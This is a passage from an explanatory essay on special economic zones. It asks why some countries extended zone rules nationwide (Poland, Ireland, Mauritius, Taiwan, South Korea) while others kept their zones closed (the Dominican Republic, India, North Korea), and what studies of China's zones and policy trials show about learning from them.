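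The remaining permits expire on 31 December 2026, and a firm that has not used all its relief by then loses the rest. The ministry confirmed this in April in a reply to a member of parliament (Ministerstwo Rozwoju i Technologii, *Odpowiedź na interpelację nr 16031*, 2026). It said that such cases were now rare, firms had known the date when they applied, and unused relief was an ordinary business risk. After that date, profits that a permit would have sheltered are taxed as usual. A firm can get relief again only by making a new investment and applying under the 2018 Act.

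The companies that manage the zones will keep operating after the zones end. Each already approves projects in its own part of the country under the 2018 Act. But the Act defined these companies by referring to the old zone law, so it would have been unclear who could approve projects once the zones ended. Parliament passed an amendment to resolve this on 22 October 2026, and the president signed it on 18 November, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent podpisał trzy ustawy; jedną zawetował* (2026).

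The amendment also extends the relief to a maximum of 20 years (Wedziuk 2026, *Sejm uchwalił reformę Polskiej Strefy Inwestycji. Największą zmianą jest dodatkowa kontrola KAS*). Business groups had hoped for a more thorough reform and objected to a new check by the head of the tax administration on projects with exemptions of 40 million złoty or more. Nobody in this debate seems to have proposed returning to zones.

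### Ireland

Ireland gave exporters a tax break nationwide before the Shannon zone existed. The government introduced relief for profits on exported goods in 1956, according to legalblog.ie's *International Tax Policy*. Shannon's 25-year exemption followed in 1958 and was more generous. The airport differed from the rest of the country mainly in its customs status, which lost much of its value as Ireland dismantled its tariffs from 1963 and then joined the European Economic Community, a customs union, in 1973.

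Membership also ended the export relief, which favoured goods sold abroad over goods sold at home and so was hard to reconcile with a common market. legalblog.ie's *Tax Rates* records that Ireland could keep the relief until 1980 under transitional arrangements, and could then charge manufacturers 10 per cent, about a quarter of the general rate at the time. The 10 per cent rate also covered manufacturers that didn't export, such as a shirt maker that sold only in Dublin, but new exporters now paid 10 per cent instead of nothing.

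The government then extended the 10 per cent tax rate to some services, but only in the Shannon free zone and later in the International Financial Services Centre (IFSC) in Dublin. A financial firm inside the IFSC could therefore pay far less tax than one that did not qualify for the scheme.

The European Commission ruled that all these low rates were "operating aid", meaning help with a firm's ordinary running costs, which European law allows only in narrow circumstances. According to European Sources Online, a database on European affairs, existing projects in Shannon and the IFSC would lose their special rate by the end of 2005, while manufacturers that already had the 10 per cent rate could keep it until 2010. The manufacturers were given longer because most had come to think of the rate as a general tax rule and could legitimately expect it to continue.

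To meet the Commission's objection, Ireland agreed in 1998 to tax all companies' trading profits at 12.5 per cent, rather than charge manufacturers the existing full rate. It cut the general rate from 40 per cent in 1995 to 12.5 per cent in 2003.

Over those years, the tax on a profit of €1 million fell by €275,000 for an ordinary company and eventually rose by €25,000 for a manufacturer. The cut for ordinary companies closed about 92 per cent of the gap between the two rates. In China's 2008 reform, more than half of the gap closed because zone firms lost their lower rate.

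European rules required Ireland to end the difference between its tax rates, but would have allowed it to do so by raising the low rate to 40 per cent. Ireland probably extended the low rate instead because it had succeeded. Foreign manufacturers had become central to the Irish economy, and a sharp tax rise might have driven them away. Ireland is therefore a better example of success leading to an extension than Mauritius or Poland, although it extended the rate only after the Commission objected to the existing arrangement.

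The same European laws had a different effect in Poland. They restrict help with running costs but allow regional aid for new investment, so Poland could keep offering relief to selected projects.

The 12.5 per cent rate still applies to trading income, according to Chambers' *Corporate Tax 2026* (2026), but the minimum rate for Irish companies now depends on their size. Under international rules, groups with revenue above €750 million have to pay an effective rate of at least 15 per cent, as Grant Thornton's *Investing in Ireland* (2022) explained before the change took effect.

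### Taiwan and South Korea

No single law extended the zone rules in Taiwan or South Korea. Both governments started with exporters. Taiwan had refunded duty on exporters' materials since the 1950s, before it had a zone, and Warr found that South Korea, among other countries, let exporters outside the zones import duty-free. For these firms, the main remaining attractions of the zones at Kaohsiung and Masan were quicker paperwork and ready-made factory sites.

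In the 1980s both governments also cut tariffs for firms that sold at home. Korea's average tariff fell from about 24 per cent in 1983 to about 8 per cent in 1994, and Taiwan's from roughly 30 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 10 per cent by the end of the decade. The United States, which bought much more from both countries than it sold to them, pressed them to open their markets. By then many of their industries could also survive with less protection.

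With an 8 per cent tariff, the fan maker described earlier would save $8 on each motor by being in the zone, down from $30, which may not be enough to justify moving a factory. A late refund would also do less harm, because only $8 per motor would be delayed.

The old zones also declined because wages rose steeply in both countries, especially in Korea after the strikes and democratic reforms of 1987. Many labour-intensive factories moved to China or South-East Asia. A firm that could no longer afford to sew cloth in Masan gained little from importing it duty-free. Lower tariffs gave new firms less reason to choose a zone, but higher wages better explain why the old firms left.

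The zones' success can have played only a small part in the tariff cuts. Most Taiwanese and Korean exports came from factories outside them, so ministers did not need the zones as evidence that local industry could compete abroad. Both governments kept their zones. Korea turned its free export zones into free trade zones in 2000, and Taiwan renamed its export processing zones "technology industrial parks" in 2021.

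### The five cases side by side

The last column lists the causes that best fit the timing and form of each change. Governments did not always state these causes.

| Country | What zone firms had | What changed | Kind of opening | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Duty-free materials, tax relief and separate VAT rules for exporters | Flat 15 per cent tax and end of the EPZ scheme, 2006 | Extension of rules, with some privileges withdrawn | Lost trade preferences; tax simplification |
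| Poland | Exemption from income tax | Relief available nationwide under the Act of 10 May 2018; old permits expire at the end of 2026 | Extension of rules, for approved new investments only | Slow boundary changes; the zones' closing date |
| Ireland | No tax on export profits, later a 10 per cent rate | General 12.5 per cent rate, agreed in 1998 and reached in 2003 | Extension of rules, with a small withdrawal | European rules on state aid; fear of losing foreign firms |
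| Taiwan | Duty-free materials | Successive tariff cuts, mainly in the 1980s | Gradual extension of rules; zones remain | American pressure; more competitive industry |
| South Korea | Duty-free materials | Successive tariff cuts, 1980s and 1990s | Gradual extension of rules; zones remain | American pressure; more competitive industry |

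## Why do some zones stay closed, even when they succeed?

The Dominican Republic opened its first export processing zone in 1969, a year before South Korea opened Masan. The two countries were then almost equally poor, with output of $519 and $518 a head. By about 1990 the Dominican zones employed roughly 115,000 people and the Korean ones 20,000, although Korea had six times the population. Yet Korea was merging its zones into a more open national economy, while the Dominican Republic kept protecting its domestic economy outside them. The figures come from Schrank (2001), *Export Processing Zones: Free Market Islands or Bridges to Structural Transformation?*, which compares countries to explain why zones led to wider reform in some and not in others.

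### Foothold or safety valve

In one theory, a successful zone leads to wider reform. Foreign factories arrive first. Local manufacturers see that exporting is profitable and want to supply the zone or export for themselves, but tariffs on their materials hold them back. They join the foreign investors in pressing for lower tariffs, and eventually the country no longer needs a zone. An OECD study described this "life cycle" in 1984, and two United Nations bodies developed the idea in 1988. Mark Lutter, who promotes new self-governing cities, gives a similar account of China in *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, published in Cato Unbound. Lutter writes that national reform was impossible, but a few backwaters succeeded and the rest of the country copied them.

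The economist Dani Rodrik defended zones in 1999 as part of a two-track reform, in which a government frees one part of the economy and leaves the protected part alone for the time being. Nobody has to lose a market at the start, unlike under "shock therapy", where the government removes its controls all at once. For the foothold theory to hold, the free part must also grow strong enough to change the protected part.

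The other theory is that zones act as a safety valve. Engman and colleagues warned that exporters would get what they need inside the zone and stop pressing for reform. The World Bank had already worried in 1992 that governments would use their zones to "muddle along without reforms", and wanted them to liberalise the whole economy first. Carlos Despradel, a former governor of the Dominican central bank, thought this had happened in his country, though he also blamed tourism and money sent home by emigrants.

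The economist Lotta Moberg, who has written more than most on the politics of zones, sees truth in both theories. According to a summary of her 2017 book posted by Cowen (2017), zones can distract policymakers from better reforms, but they can also move a country from rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favours, to open markets. Moberg (2015) argues in *The political economy of special economic zones* that officials may create a zone to relieve pressure for reforms that would cost them their bribes. But a zone can also serve as a showcase that changes powerful people's minds.

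### What the insiders stand to lose

Insider rents are the extra income that firms or officials earn only because the government confines a privilege to the zone. A landlord in the zone can charge more for a factory site if firms can import motors duty-free only there. An official who decides which firms may enter can take bribes to admit them.

Some of the people who earn these rents are outside the zone. The steel makers in the earlier example charged $90 at home for steel that cost $60 abroad, which they could do only while duty-free steel stayed behind the second line. Zone exporters may have less to lose if the zone opens, because they sell at world prices, which don't fall when other factories in the country also get duty-free materials. But the exporters might have to pay more for workers.

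Small zones are the easiest to abuse, according to Moberg's *The Political Economy of Special Economic Zones* (2018). Many countries allow a zone that consists of a single factory, so an official who wants to enrich a relative can designate the relative's firm as a zone. In a zone the size of a city, the government has to offer the same terms to thousands of firms and can't easily favour one. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since Mauritius gave export status to individual factories and still extended the rules eventually.

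Success can also give officials a reason to abandon their rents. Moberg and Tarko (2021), in *Special economic zones and liberalization avalanches*, conclude that most zones fail because of rent-seeking but that successful ones bring economic and political benefits to other regions. An official who has relied on favours from a few protected firms may gain more by taxing many growing ones. Officials elsewhere then have a reason to copy the zone. *Why No Chinese Miracle in Africa?*, an earlier version of the paper, contrasts China with Ghana and predicts that liberalization will spread in this way where local governments control their own revenue and the elite is divided. China in the 1980s fits that description well, with its provinces already competing for privileges.

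### A rule for when to open

A simple rule puts these forces together. A government opens a zone when

G > wR + T + H

G is the expected gain to everyone except the insiders and the treasury. R is the insider rents that opening would destroy, and w is the insiders' political weight, or how much the government values a dollar of their income relative to a dollar of anyone else's. T is lost revenue, and H is expected harm, such as the damage from a reform that goes wrong.

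A zone's success can change several of these at once. The table shows two examples with invented numbers. In both, the government counts insiders' losses double.

| $ million a year | Untested rules, before success | Untested rules, after success | Duty-free materials, before success | Duty-free materials, after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (G) | 80 | 160 | 150 | 110 |
| Insider rents, counted double (wR) | 40 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
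| Lost revenue (T) | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected harm (H) | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost to the government | 100 | 90 | 110 | 130 |
| Decision | Stay closed | Open | Open | Stay closed |

In the first illustration, success makes opening more likely. The zone tries rules that are new to the country. At first officials see a 40 per cent chance that the rules would bring $200 million a year nationwide and a 60 per cent chance that they would do $50 million of damage, so the expected gain is $80 million and the expected harm is $30 million. After the zone does well, officials raise the chance of success to 80 per cent. The insiders then have more to protect, but the better odds easily outweigh that.

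In the second illustration, success makes opening less likely. The zone offers duty-free materials, whose effects are already known. While the zone is small, exporters across the country would gain from extending the rules, and the government is willing to do so. Then the zone does well and many of those exporters move in. They now get their $40 million gain inside the zone, so it is no longer a reason to open, and the insiders' rents have grown from $40 million to $50 million. A government that gave insiders no extra weight would still open the zone, since opening would cost $80 million and bring a gain of $110 million.

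The weight is the hardest part to measure. Anyone who chooses it after the event can make the rule fit any decision, so a real case is a useful test only if there is separate evidence of who wanted what.

### The Dominican Republic

Gulf & Western, an American conglomerate that owned much of the sugar industry around La Romana, set up the first Dominican zone and used it to soften local opposition to its presence. Growth was slow at first. According to Moberg, the country had only four zones in 1985, with 31,000 workers in 136 firms, but employment then nearly quadrupled in about five years.

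The foothold theory predicts that local suppliers will grow up around such zones and press for reform. This happened in Korea, where by 1980 zone firms bought almost 35 per cent of their light equipment and components from local companies. But Dominican zone firms imported about $2.4 billion of equipment and materials in 1997 and bought only roughly $13 million worth locally, about half of one per cent of the total.

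The United States aid agency had tried to create the missing suppliers. Its Industrial Linkages Program, which ended in 1993, was supposed to find 40 local manufacturers and bring about $80 million of sales to the zones. It found 12, with sales of $4 million. These manufacturers made things like cardboard boxes and rubber bands. Consultants reported that some industries the zones needed did not exist in the country and others could not meet the required quality or volume. Many of the remaining manufacturers seemed "perfectly satisfied" with their profits in the protected home market and saw no reason to risk them.

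The country had a law that let outside suppliers import their materials duty-free, but an overzealous and often corrupt customs service limited its use. Even if the law had worked, it might not have produced many exporters, because a factory that has made small batches for a captive market has a lot to learn before it can supply an American clothing firm.

Schrank concludes that the size of the home market largely decides which theory is right. In a large country, some protected firms grow efficient enough to export and then want reform. In a small country, protected firms stay small and uncompetitive, and they cite the jobs and foreign currency from the zone as a reason to keep their tariffs. The critical test is Mexico, a large country without Korea's capable bureaucracy. Clothing export factories in the Mexican interior, where industry was older, bought 15 per cent of their inputs in Mexico,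 compared with 6 per cent for those at the American border. For toys and sporting goods, the figures were 82 and 15 per cent. Mexico later joined the North American Free Trade Agreement, which largely ended the special status of these factories.

Schrank also compared 20 countries around 1990. With the age of the zones taken into account, the ratio of zone jobs to other industrial jobs was about a third lower in a country with twice the population. One measure of how well countries were governed made little difference. But this pattern could arise without any political cause. Zone factories sell to the world, so their workforce need not grow with the home population, while the workforce in the rest of industry usually does. If the number of zone jobs were unrelated to population, doubling the population would roughly halve the ratio. The result held when Schrank adjusted for how much each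 country traded, but that answers only part of this objection.

Several small countries don't fit the theory either. Ireland and Mauritius, which both have fewer people than the Dominican Republic, extended their zone rules. Honduras, with about five million people in 1990, declared the whole country a free zone area in 1998, as Moberg notes. A small market may mean fewer local reformers, but governments can evidently act without them.

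The Dominican evidence still favours the safety valve explanation. Moberg argues that successive governments have balanced the protected firms against the exporters, and that zone investors already have the market access and tax benefits they want. Around 2007 and 2008, facing tougher competition in clothing, the government offered wage subsidies to all zone firms and cheap loans to zone textile companies. Mauritius, facing the same competition, had just abolished its separate scheme.

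The Dominican government did reduce the separation, and its trade commitments to other countries were a large part of the reason. It removed the requirement that zone firms export a minimum share of their output, product by product, to meet its commitments to the World Trade Organization, according to *Special Economic Zones and WTO Compliance* (2017). It also lowered tariffs on American goods under a trade agreement that took effect in the country in 2007. Zone exporters stood to gain from that agreement because it secured their access to American buyers, so the zones may have helped reform a little.

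Keeping the zones separate was not necessarily a mistake. *Economic Development Strategies in the Dominican Republic* (Pozo, Sánchez-Fung and Santos-Paulino, 2010) describes zones that ran in parallel to the rest of the economy as one of three parts of a successful strategy. The safety-valve theory only implies that the country might have done even better with wider reform, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

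### India

For decades, India's zones were too small to be either a foothold or a safety valve. On Schrank's argument they should have been good footholds, because India has one of the world's largest home markets. But the country still had only two zones in 1984, and zones never supplied more than 4 per cent of its exports before 1996. Moberg blames central planning for some of this. Officials in Delhi put the first zone at Kandla and another at Falta, near Kolkata, although both places lacked industry and the infrastructure for it. India began cutting its tariffs nationally in 1991, during a currency crisis, and the zones played almost no part in that change.

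Officials, however, could earn rents even from a mediocre zone. As of 2005, most companies had to deal with 15 authorities to get into a zone. In a survey that Moberg cites, more than 60 per cent of zone firms said they frequently made "irregular payments" to customs or zone staff. Wider reform would have removed many of the permissions these officials were selling.

India's Special Economic Zones Act of 2005 was an attempt to copy China. It encouraged private developers, gave state governments a larger role and promised a single office for approvals. By the end of 2010 the government had approved 580 zones, but only 112 were exporting. Many of the others were used for property speculation, and farmers fought the loss of their land, sometimes violently. In some cases the government reportedly used compulsory purchase to pass land to developers cheaply. The Act therefore created a new insider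 rent, which developers could collect without attracting any factories.

By December 2025, India's zones had grown to employ 3.17 million people, and their exports over the previous nine months came to 11.7 trillion rupees, 32 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Union Budget 2026–27* (2026). But under Section 30 of the Act, the government still charges full import duty on what the zones sell to the rest of India.

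The 2026 budget relaxed this for one year. Manufacturers in the zones may sell goods domestically at reduced duty, up to a limit of 30 per cent of their highest annual exports. India Shipping News' *Government notifies Conditional Concessional Customs Duty for SEZ to Domestic Tariff Area* reports that about 1,200 firms should benefit. The finance ministry's announcement, which appears in Tax Heal's *Relief to be effective from April 1, 2026 to March 31, 2027* (2026), also requires a factory to have been operating by 31 March 2025 and to add at least 20 per cent to the value of its materials. Some sensitive sectors are excluded.

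Few firms have used the concession. In September, Dey (2026) reported in *Govt likely to extend SEZ duty relief beyond a year* that the government was likely to extend it beyond the first year. Under a more generous proposal that emerged in August, zone firms would pay duty only on the imported materials in the goods they sell at home, according to Raj (2026) in *SEZ Units Domestic Sales*. For the fan maker in the first example, with a 40 per cent tariff on fans, that would reduce the duty from $64 to $30 a fan.

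A 17-member committee is also considering larger changes to zone policy, including how zones fit with India's other schemes for exporters, according to The Pioneer's *Commerce Ministry calls stakeholders’ meet on June 30 on SEZ issues* (2026).

The government said it made this small concession because disruption to world trade had left zone factories with spare capacity, although total zone exports were still rising. The cap and the excluded sectors reflect the protected producers' influence. As the foothold theory predicts, zone firms gain from the measure, but they gain better access to Indian customers only for themselves, while factories outside the zones just face more competition. Zone firms can lobby hard to open the border without asking the government to extend their privileges to anyone else.

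### North Korea

North Korea has kept its zones closed, mostly for reasons other than tariffs. In 1991 it created the Rajin-Sonbong zone, now called Rason, in the far north-east beside China and Russia. The government fenced the zone off, and North Koreans from elsewhere need a permit to enter. Foreign investors largely stayed away in the 1990s, so for years the zone had little success for the rest of the country to copy.

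One rule did spread beyond the zone. In 1997 the authorities set the exchange rate in the zone at about 200 won to the dollar, when the official rate elsewhere was about 2. In 2002 they devalued the won nationally to about 150. The zone may have served as a trial, although the black market had already made the old rate meaningless. The government did not extend the zone's openness to foreign business to the rest of the country.

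The Kaesong industrial complex, just north of the border with South Korea, did much better as a business. It began production in 2004, and by 2015 more than 120 South Korean companies employed over 50,000 North Koreans there. The companies paid wages in dollars to the North Korean authorities, who passed on part of the money to the workers in local currency and goods. North Korea withdrew all the workers for several months in 2013 during a military confrontation. South Korea shut the complex in February 2016, after the North tested a nuclear weapon and launched a long-range rocket.

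In the rule's terms, the main insider was the government itself. It would have lost its hold on the dollars if workers and firms had been free to deal with each other directly. It also expected far more harm than a failed reform would cause, because ordinary contact with richer South Koreans could undermine the regime's account of the world. South Korean managers used to hand out chocolate snack cakes, which workers resold in northern markets until the authorities stopped it. More success at Kaesong would have meant more such contact, giving the government a stronger reason to keep the fence.

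Neither theory can explain much here. A zone can be a foothold for reform only if firms or officials are free to press for it, and a safety valve only if there is some pressure to relieve.

### Zones with nothing to extend

Many zones may have stayed closed simply because they failed and their governments had nothing worth extending. Lant Pritchett, a development economist who replied to Lutter, doubts that new cities with their own rules can do much for poor countries. Pritchett argues that states with good institutions don't need such cities, and that states with bad ones will plunder or undermine them. Pritchett also thinks China may be the only place where special economic zones have worked in the past forty years. That is too strong, since Warr found positive returns in Malaysia, Indonesia and Korea, but failure is common.

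In August 2026 the Indian government told parliament that 95 of India's 372 notified zones were not operating (Dey, 2026, *More than 25% of notified SEZs non-operational, govt tells Parliament*). Chen judges that zones in India and Africa have generally not done very well, for reasons including weak infrastructure, excessive bureaucracy and disputes over land.

UNCTAD's worldwide total of nearly 5,400 includes zones whether or not they have attracted any firms. Many were still new, so it would be unfair to call all the empty ones failures. Even Shenzhen's initial construction took about five years, according to an estimate in *Economic Growth or Sowing the Seeds of Destruction?* (Herlevi, 2017).

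Counts of idle zones probably understate how many zones fail, because a zone full of factories can still cost a country more than it brings in. Moberg suspects that most unsuccessful zones are of this kind. They can receive subsidies for decades without anyone calculating the total, whereas an empty zone embarrasses its government and may lose its funding.

Failure doesn't explain why the Dominican zones stayed closed, since they grew for two decades beside a protected economy, or why India's zones are closed today. Nor does it explain why governments keep weak zones. China had 6,866 development zones by 2003, up from 1,951 in 1992. Local governments competed for too few foreign projects, so many zones stood partly empty. Officials kept creating them because they earned fees from the land, so a zone could make money for the people who ran it even if it was a bad investment for the country.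 Herlevi observes that governments usually intend zones to be temporary, but that zones create interests that make them last.

A zone's failure is also weak evidence against its rules. At Calabar in Nigeria, the government planned a zone around a port that it meant to dredge for larger ships. The dredging did not happen for several years, so firms had to send their goods to Lagos by lorry. They also ran their own generators because the power supply was unreliable. Much of the zone stood idle, so nobody could tell from Calabar whether lower tariffs would have helped Nigeria.

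## Did success in the zones show that the rules would work elsewhere?

Firms stayed away from Calabar for reasons that had little to do with its rules. Shenzhen's rules were also only part of its appeal, since Hong Kong was next door and the central government had moved thousands of army engineers there to build. Before extending a zone's rules, a government needs to know how much of the zone's growth the rules caused, and whether they would do as much in a town with no port and less ambitious officials.

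### What zones did for the places that got them

Many of China's zone cities were already richer than other cities before they got their zones, so economists compare how cities changed over time. If output grows by 50 per cent in a city with a new zone and by 30 per cent in a similar city without one, they credit the zone with the difference. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two cities would have grown at the same rate without the zone.

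Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2013), in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, studied 276 cities between 1988 and 2010. Cities got their zones in different years, so the researchers could compare each city with others in the same province that had no zone at the time. A zone approved by the central government raised a city's output by about 12 per cent in their simplest estimate, and by about 20 per cent when they let the effect build up over time. The gain levelled off after roughly ten years and came mainly from investment in physical capital, such as factories and machinery.

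Alder and colleagues tested whether Beijing had given zones to cities that were about to grow quickly anyway. They still found an effect on output in the inland provinces, where Beijing gave zones mostly to provincial capitals and so had less room to choose promising cities. Cities also did not start pulling ahead just before they got their zones. Because local officials might have inflated their output figures, Alder and colleagues checked electricity use and satellite measurements of light, and again found a clear effect. When they pooled these zones with the ones that provinces had approved, however, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

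The economist Jin Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared municipalities that got a zone early with those that got one later. These were probably more alike than places with and without zones, since all of them eventually got one. Foreign investment rose without displacing domestic investment, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Alder and colleagues note that her results were strongest for foreign investment, exports and the output of foreign firms, and less robust for other outcomes.

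The most detailed study is *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, by Lu, Jin Wang and Zhu (2019). It covers the zones set up between 2005 and 2008, most of them approved by provinces. The researchers used censuses of every manufacturing firm in China in 2004 and 2008 to compare villages inside the new zones with villages outside. After two years, the zone areas had 58 per cent more capital, 35 per cent more jobs, 49 per cent more output and 29 per cent more firms than they would otherwise have had.

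On those figures, capital per worker rose by about 17 per cent and output per worker by about 10 per cent. Productivity, after allowing for the extra capital, rose by only 1.5 per cent within a year. This makes sense for zones that offered investors tax breaks and cheap land. Alder and colleagues may have found so little effect when they included provincial zones because a zone can transform a few villages without much affecting the output of a whole city.

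None of these studies can measure how the original rules affected Shenzhen. The city data begin eight years after Shenzhen's zone opened, and by 2005 many of the rules tried there were already national law.

### New factories or moved ones?

A zone can look successful just by taking firms from its neighbours. Suppose two villages have 100 factory jobs each. One joins a zone, and a factory with 20 jobs moves there from the other. The zone village now has 120 jobs and its neighbour 80, a difference of 50 per cent, even though the move created no new jobs.

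Lu and colleagues tested whether zones took firms from their neighbours by dividing the area around each zone into rings at different distances. If zones did this, the nearest ring should have lost the most, but the researchers found little sign of that. Alder and colleagues found that the outlying parts of each prefecture, the larger district around a city, gained too. Jin Wang found that foreign investment rose by more than relocating firms could explain.

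Together these tests make it unlikely that the zones mostly took firms from nearby, but Alder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out losses further away, in other prefectures. If a foreign carmaker chooses a zone in Wuhan over an ordinary site in Changsha, the plant counts as new because no factory has moved, but China would have got it anyway. Jin Wang also found that zones created later brought smaller benefits and distorted firms' choice of location more. The government may have used up the best sites, or the privileges may have been worth less once many places had them.

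Lu and colleagues estimate that the zones brought benefits worth $22.6 billion in 2006–2008 and cost $7 billion in tax concessions, a net gain of about $15.6 billion. This estimate leaves out other possible costs, such as roads and cheap land. More importantly, the gain can't be scaled up to the whole country. If every firm in China paid the zones' low tax rates, the government would lose far more revenue and no Chinese city would have a tax advantage over another.

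### What Beijing could learn from 633 trials

Zones are one form of the point-to-surface method, and Wang and Yang studied how much Beijing could learn from it. They collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that contained the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" or "experimental zones", and used them to identify 633 policy experiments. These were started by 98 central ministries and commissions, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance. The detailed numbers are in their 2021 working paper, and their 2025 article in the Journal of Political Economy reaches the same main conclusions.

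About 46 per cent of the trials never became national policy, a figure repeated in The Economist's *China has a celebrated history of policy experiments* (2022). It probably covers only finished trials. Wang and Yang also report that 62 per cent of trials with a timetable for national adoption went national, compared with 36 per cent of those without one. The average of these two rates, weighted by the number of trials in each group, is about 44 per cent, but if 46 per cent of all trials never went national, it should be 54. Counting the roughly 104 trials still running as not yet national would explain nearly all of the gap.

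The data include only trials that the central government had formally endorsed. Many local ideas never got that far, so the failure rate for all new policies must be higher. Still, Beijing was clearly willing to reject policies, since it dropped nearly half of the trials it had endorsed.

China's planning agency says that trial sites "should be fairly representative". To check whether they were, Wang and Yang compared output per head in the chosen places and elsewhere in the year before each trial. For county trials, they compared counties only with others in the same province. The chosen places were richer in 80.7 per cent of the trials, whereas random selection would have made them richer in about half.

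Starting with richer places could make sense if their officials are better able to handle complicated policies. But the simpler trials, which involved a single ministry, were slightly more biased toward richer places than the complex ones. The bias was also larger when Beijing had set no timetable for national adoption. The lack of a timetable suggests that Beijing was less sure about the policy and had more to learn from a fair test.

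Officials' career incentives explain part of the bias. Officials who took part in a successful trial were about 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, and a failed trial brought no such benefit. Prefectures ran more trials when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. A ministry also gave a province about 29 per cent more trials after someone who had worked there became its minister. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to such political motives. The central government also avoided places with recent unrest, perhaps because it didn't want a reform to make things worse.

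### Extra effort, and a centre that did not allow for it

Local governments also tried harder during trials. Wang and Yang found that counties testing a policy spent about 5 per cent more on the area it covered, such as farming for a farm policy, relative to their other spending and to spending on the same area in counties outside the trial. The increase was larger where local leaders had more to gain from promotion. Counties that adopted policies only when they went national did not increase their spending in this way.

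Beijing could still have drawn the right conclusions if it had allowed for the richer sites and the extra effort. Wang and Yang tested whether it did by looking at windfalls that local governments received during trials. Local governments earn more from converting farmland for building when interest rates fall, especially where the land is flat enough to build on. These windfalls have nothing to do with whether the policy on trial works, yet if a trial county's land revenue doubled in a year, Beijing was 2.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy nationwide.

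That is a small effect for such a large windfall. A change of local leader during the trial had a larger effect. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the policy's chance of going national rose by 7.1 percentage points. The central government seems to have mistaken some of the effects of local money and ambition for merit in the policy.

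After a policy went national, counties that had not taken part in the trial grew faster if their income and public finances resembled those of the trial sites. Testing policies mostly in richer places can therefore produce national policies that suit those places and widen the gap between regions.

A policy that works in richer places may fail in poorer ones, so testing it in both may help. In a trial that began in 2003, Beijing let some provinces manage their counties directly, bypassing the prefectures in between. The first counties to take part were mostly richer, and their economies benefited, but poorer counties did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out if the whole country had adopted the policy. The trial later spread to many poorer counties and ended in 2015 without becoming national policy. Testing it in poorer places may have saved Beijing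 from a mistake, although Wang and Yang don't say that this was why the trial ended.

### Splitting a trial's gain into policy, site and effort

Suppose a policy costs $40 a resident and, in a trial, raises output by $100 a year for each resident of the participating counties. Those counties were rich and their officials made a special effort, so although the policy looks like an obvious success, Beijing has seen only the bottom-right figure in this table. All the numbers are invented.

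| Gain per resident | Ordinary effort | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer county | $20 | $30 |
| Richer county | $50 | $100 |

Once the policy is national, officials make only an ordinary effort, because running the same programme as everyone else won't get them promoted. The gain before costs is then $20 a resident in poorer counties, where four-fifths of the population live, and $50 in richer ones. The average is 0.8 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26, so after paying the $40 cost, the country is $14 a resident worse off. Richer counties still gain $10 a resident, while poorer ones lose $20.

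So only $26 of the original $100 would remain in an average county without the extra effort. The other $74 came from the site and the effort, and the split between them depends on which is counted first. Moving the policy from an average county to a richer one adds $24, and extra effort there adds another $50. If the extra effort comes first, it adds only $18 in an average county, and moving to a richer one then adds $56.

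| Part of the $100 gain | Counting the site first | Counting the effort first |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $26 | $26 |
| Site | $24 | $56 |
| Effort | $50 | $18 |

The two columns differ because the same effort achieves more in a richer county. Wang and Yang do not split the bias in real trials for a related reason: richer places also tend to have more ambitious officials, so the two advantages occur together. A trial in randomly chosen counties where officials made no extra effort would measure the $26 directly.

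The example matches Wang and Yang's estimate that a policy's effect on local growth fell by 74 per cent outside the trial sites. Their wording leaves some doubt about what this number measures, though. They say the figure rises to 85 per cent when they account for the sites and officials' career incentives, and that Beijing could use such information to judge trials better. That would make more sense if 74 and 85 per cent were the shares of the effect that survived. The national gain in the example would then be $74, and the policy would be well worth its cost.

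Even if every trial were fair, policies would on average do somewhat worse after wider adoption than they did in the trials, because governments adopt the policies that did best and some of those did well by luck.

### Are biased trials better than none?

Shaoda Wang, who wrote the working paper with Yang, told The Economist that China's approach is a "huge improvement" on introducing every central policy without a trial. This is his judgement rather than a result of the paper, which leaves the overall benefit of experimenting to future research.

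However, a trial that is biased towards success is still informative when it fails. If a policy costs $40 and brings a gain of only $30 in a rich county whose officials are doing their best, it's unlikely to be worth adopting anywhere else. The exception is a policy designed for poor places, such as one that helps farmers who can't get loans. Biased trials can therefore stop the worst policies while few people are affected, even though they let some bad ones through.

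### Reforms that began without permission

China's most important reforms may not have come from official trials. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2025) traces 25 major reforms between 1976 and 2005 using county gazetteers, the official local chronicles. The gazetteers record more than 1.8 million events, such as a county's first contracts with farming households. A reform gets a higher "bottom-up" score if many counties adopted it before Beijing gave any consent, and if it spread gradually rather than suddenly after a central order.

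Household farming, which let families keep what they grew beyond a quota, has the highest score. About 10 per cent of counties had started it by 1978, when it was still banned. The tax-sharing reform of 1994 has the lowest score. No county in the gazetteers adopted it before Beijing began its own trial.

The first 3 per cent of counties to adopt a reform tended to be further from a railway than other counties, especially when the reform was bottom-up. Before bottom-up reforms, they also had fewer visits from the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership. Chen and colleagues think less scrutiny made it safer to try something national leaders might not like.

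This seems to contradict Wang and Yang because the two studies cover different stages. Wang and Yang's data begin when Beijing endorses a trial, by which time a remote county may have been trying the idea for a year or two. Remote counties also weren't necessarily poor. Among otherwise similar counties in the same province, those with higher output per head were more likely to be pioneers.

In conference slides discussing the paper, Shaoda Wang (2025) suggested another explanation, that these counties may have been desperate and had nothing to lose. Counties with less tax revenue did start more bottom-up reforms, which gives this some support. In 1992 Zhucheng, a small city in Shandong, sold many of its state firms to their employees because the firms' losses were straining its budget. Privatisation was unconstitutional at the time, but the central government approved it nationally five years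 later. However, the pioneers had higher output per head, which fits Wang's explanation less well.

Wang also worries about survival bias, because a list of 25 famous reforms will mostly contain ones that worked. Chen and colleagues included some that Beijing later reversed, such as the urban credit cooperatives, but small failures that nobody remembers are still missing from the list.

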